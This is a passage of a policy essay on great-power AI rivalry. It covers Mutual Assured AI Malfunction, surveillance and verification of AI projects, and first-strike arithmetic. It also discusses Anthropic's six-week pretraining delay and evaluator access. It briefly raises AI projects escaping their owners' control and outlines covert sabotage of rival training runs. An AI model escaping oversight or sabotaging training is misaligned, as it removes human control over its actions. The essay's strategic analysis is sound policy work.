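A government that knows where a rival's most important data centre is can also attack it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to make this threat the basis of stability. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner lasting dominance or escape its owner's control. They think this is already the situation, because a large data centre is hard to protect from hackers and impossible to protect from hypersonic missiles.

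Surveillance comes into every stage of the plan:

1. Spies learn what a rival is building and where. For most AI companies, Hendrycks and his co-authors think, an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough.
2. Analysts judge whether the project is dangerous or merely serves customers.
3. If it is dangerous, agents quietly corrupt its training or damage its chips.
4. If that fails, the government moves to open cyberattacks, and possibly to missiles.

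The threat also gives a government a way to demand inspections. The host has a reason to accept them, because a rival is less likely to attack a data centre that inspectors have cleared. This partly reverses the usual problem with access. In Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq feared that inspectors would help its enemies attack, but here the host would fear an attack if it refused inspections.

But the inspectors would still learn where to strike. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. If American surveillance improved and Chinese surveillance did not, the United States could disable Chinese projects while its own went unseen.

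Better surveillance could also make sabotage harder, because a company can use AI to watch its own staff and networks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that covert sabotage might then stop working, leaving only the threat of missile strikes. A government would be reluctant to carry out that threat, and its rival might not believe the threat until it was too late.

False alarms are another danger. With the alarm system in the first worked example, a government that attacked after every alarm would hit an innocent project about two times out of three. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI inspectors and agreed steps of escalation partly to prevent such mistakes, but their plan requires a quick decision when a rival seems close to a breakthrough, which leaves little time for checking.

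Sabotage also works best against large targets. If developers can train a dangerous model on a few hundred chips in an ordinary building, there may be nothing conspicuous to attack. The plan would then restrain large, visible projects but not a small covert one.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely attacks of this kind are. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low end.

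### If the ocean became transparent

Missile submarines discourage a first strike only while they stay hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals where the submarines are, among possible breakthroughs that might undo the nuclear balance. They give no evidence that anyone is close to achieving it.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why even the possibility matters. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys all the other side's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of the strike itself. A purely calculating government would strike only if the prize were larger than

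(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose the defender has eight submarines at sea, D is 1,000 and I is 10. If the attacker has an independent 80% chance of finding and sinking each submarine, it has a 17% chance of sinking them all, and the prize would have to exceed about 5,000. If the chance for each is 99%, it has a 92% chance of sinking them all, and the prize would only have to exceed about 95.

The first figure understates the danger because it assumes independence. A new method that finds one submarine would probably find others of the same design, so the danger could arrive suddenly. But navies can change their routes, use decoys and make their boats quieter, and Geist's work on deception gives some reason to expect them to keep up.

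Software that picks out a hidden data centre from weak and noisy signals has a lot in common with software for finding a submarine, even though an agreement on AI would not need sensors in the ocean. A government can promise to use the software only to find data centres, but its rival would find that promise hard to check.

The paper is more pessimistic about AI. Fear of retaliation discourages a first strike, but the paper argues that no similar fear would discourage countries from racing to human-level AI, because the loser would be unable to retaliate. This assumes that victory would be complete, which many specialists doubt.

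### Why a leader would accept being watched

The leader usually loses more from monitoring than the follower does, because the follower learns what is possible, how long it has left and perhaps what to attack. A leader who was sure of winning safely would have little reason to allow monitoring.

Leaders are rarely that sure. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing or a disaster is worth nothing, and a monitored agreement is worth 60. The value of racing is then

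100 × w × (1 − d) × (1 − f),

where w is the chance of finishing first, d is the chance that the technology causes a disaster, and f is the chance that a rival steals or destroys the winner's advantage before it can use it.

| The leader's situation | w | d | f | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 95% | 5% | 0% | 90 | Race |
| Unsure of its lead | 60% | 5% | 0% | 57 | Agree |
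| Afraid of the technology | 95% | 40% | 0% | 57 | Agree |
| Holding a fragile advantage | 95% | 5% | 40% | 54 | Agree |
| Moderately worried about all three | 85% | 15% | 20% | 58 | Agree |

The last row may be the most realistic. No single doubt is large enough to change the leader's mind, but together they are.

A leader unsure of its lead has less reason to agree to limits if monitoring shows that the lead is secure, and more reason if it shows that the race is close. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is most dangerous when it is close and everyone knows it. Learning that the race is close can therefore lead to a race to the bottom or to a treaty, depending on whether the rivals have a workable agreement available. That is a good argument for designing verification before anyone needs it. It also suggests agreeing on limits before exchanging details about capabilities, while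 both sides still think they might be behind.

The leader could also offer the follower something in return for holding back. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize is large, this trade works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

Patell and Guest give a different reason for a leader to reassure its rivals: frightened rivals may attack. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that AI can give one country decisive power, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that Washington would use it to threaten China's survival. Multiplied together, these give a 12.5% chance of such a threat. If Beijing would attack only above 10%, Washington just has to persuade it to lower the third estimate from 50% to 40%.

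Monitoring could make this reassurance much harder. If inspectors confirmed that AI was decisive and that the United States was about to have it, the first two figures would rise to 100%, and Washington would have to bring the last one down to 10%. Patell and Guest consider reassurance very difficult when a rival is certain of American dominance. A country that would suffer for breaking a promise today may face few consequences once it has become far more powerful, and the people who made the promise may have left office. Patell and Guest expect restraint to work better under realistic uncertainty, which is a reason for monitors to verify limits without revealing how far ahead the leader is.

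### Anthropic's six-week delay

Much of this applies to companies too. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of leading AI laboratories, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. In November one of the leading companies slowed down slightly anyway.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from his announcement. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

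His reasons resemble the rows of the table. In September he had described his fear of the technology in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), citing faster progress and the break-in at Hugging Face. Better protection for the weights would make Anthropic's advantage less fragile. The lead is also uncertain, since he estimates that American companies are no more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He still opposes a full pause, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

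He called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Both claims can be true, because starting one training run six weeks late could cost Anthropic sales while its researchers keep improving their methods.

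It is unclear whether a rival could tell if the delay was real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and be using the time to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

| What a rival might ask | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
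| Did Anthropic's computing fall? | Satellite images of cooling equipment | The chips can stay busy with customers and other research |
| Did pretraining wait until January? | Outside evaluators inside the company | The rival has to trust the evaluators |
| Would it otherwise have started in November? | Internal plans and staff testimony | Plans change, and outsiders never saw them |
| Did the delay slow progress? | The quality and timing of later models | The answer comes late and has many possible causes |

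The third row is the hardest, because confirming a delay requires knowing what would otherwise have happened, and even perfect surveillance of Anthropic's computers couldn't show that.

The second row is more promising. Amodei calls evaluators with employee-like access the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and in October Anthropic began giving a team from METR that access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments, but that some information, such as compute and training details, is too sensitive to make public. METR could therefore confirm the delay without revealing how the next model works. OpenAI might accept METR's word, but Beijing would have less reason to trust an American organisation reporting on an American company.

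Openness has already spread a little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the access Anthropic gives evaluators, and on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but thinks it falls short of employee-like access.

Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This promise is easier to check than the first because it has a fixed length and forbids a specific use, so an evaluator with access to the company's usage records could look for violations. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. Lifland estimates that if the restriction applied throughout the period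 of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times the effect he expects from the six-week delay.

Lifland would go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. China would need to see that the research had stopped, but research leaves fewer traces than a training run. A promise not to start any training run above a stated size before a stated date would be easier to verify, though every competitor would also learn how long it had to catch up.
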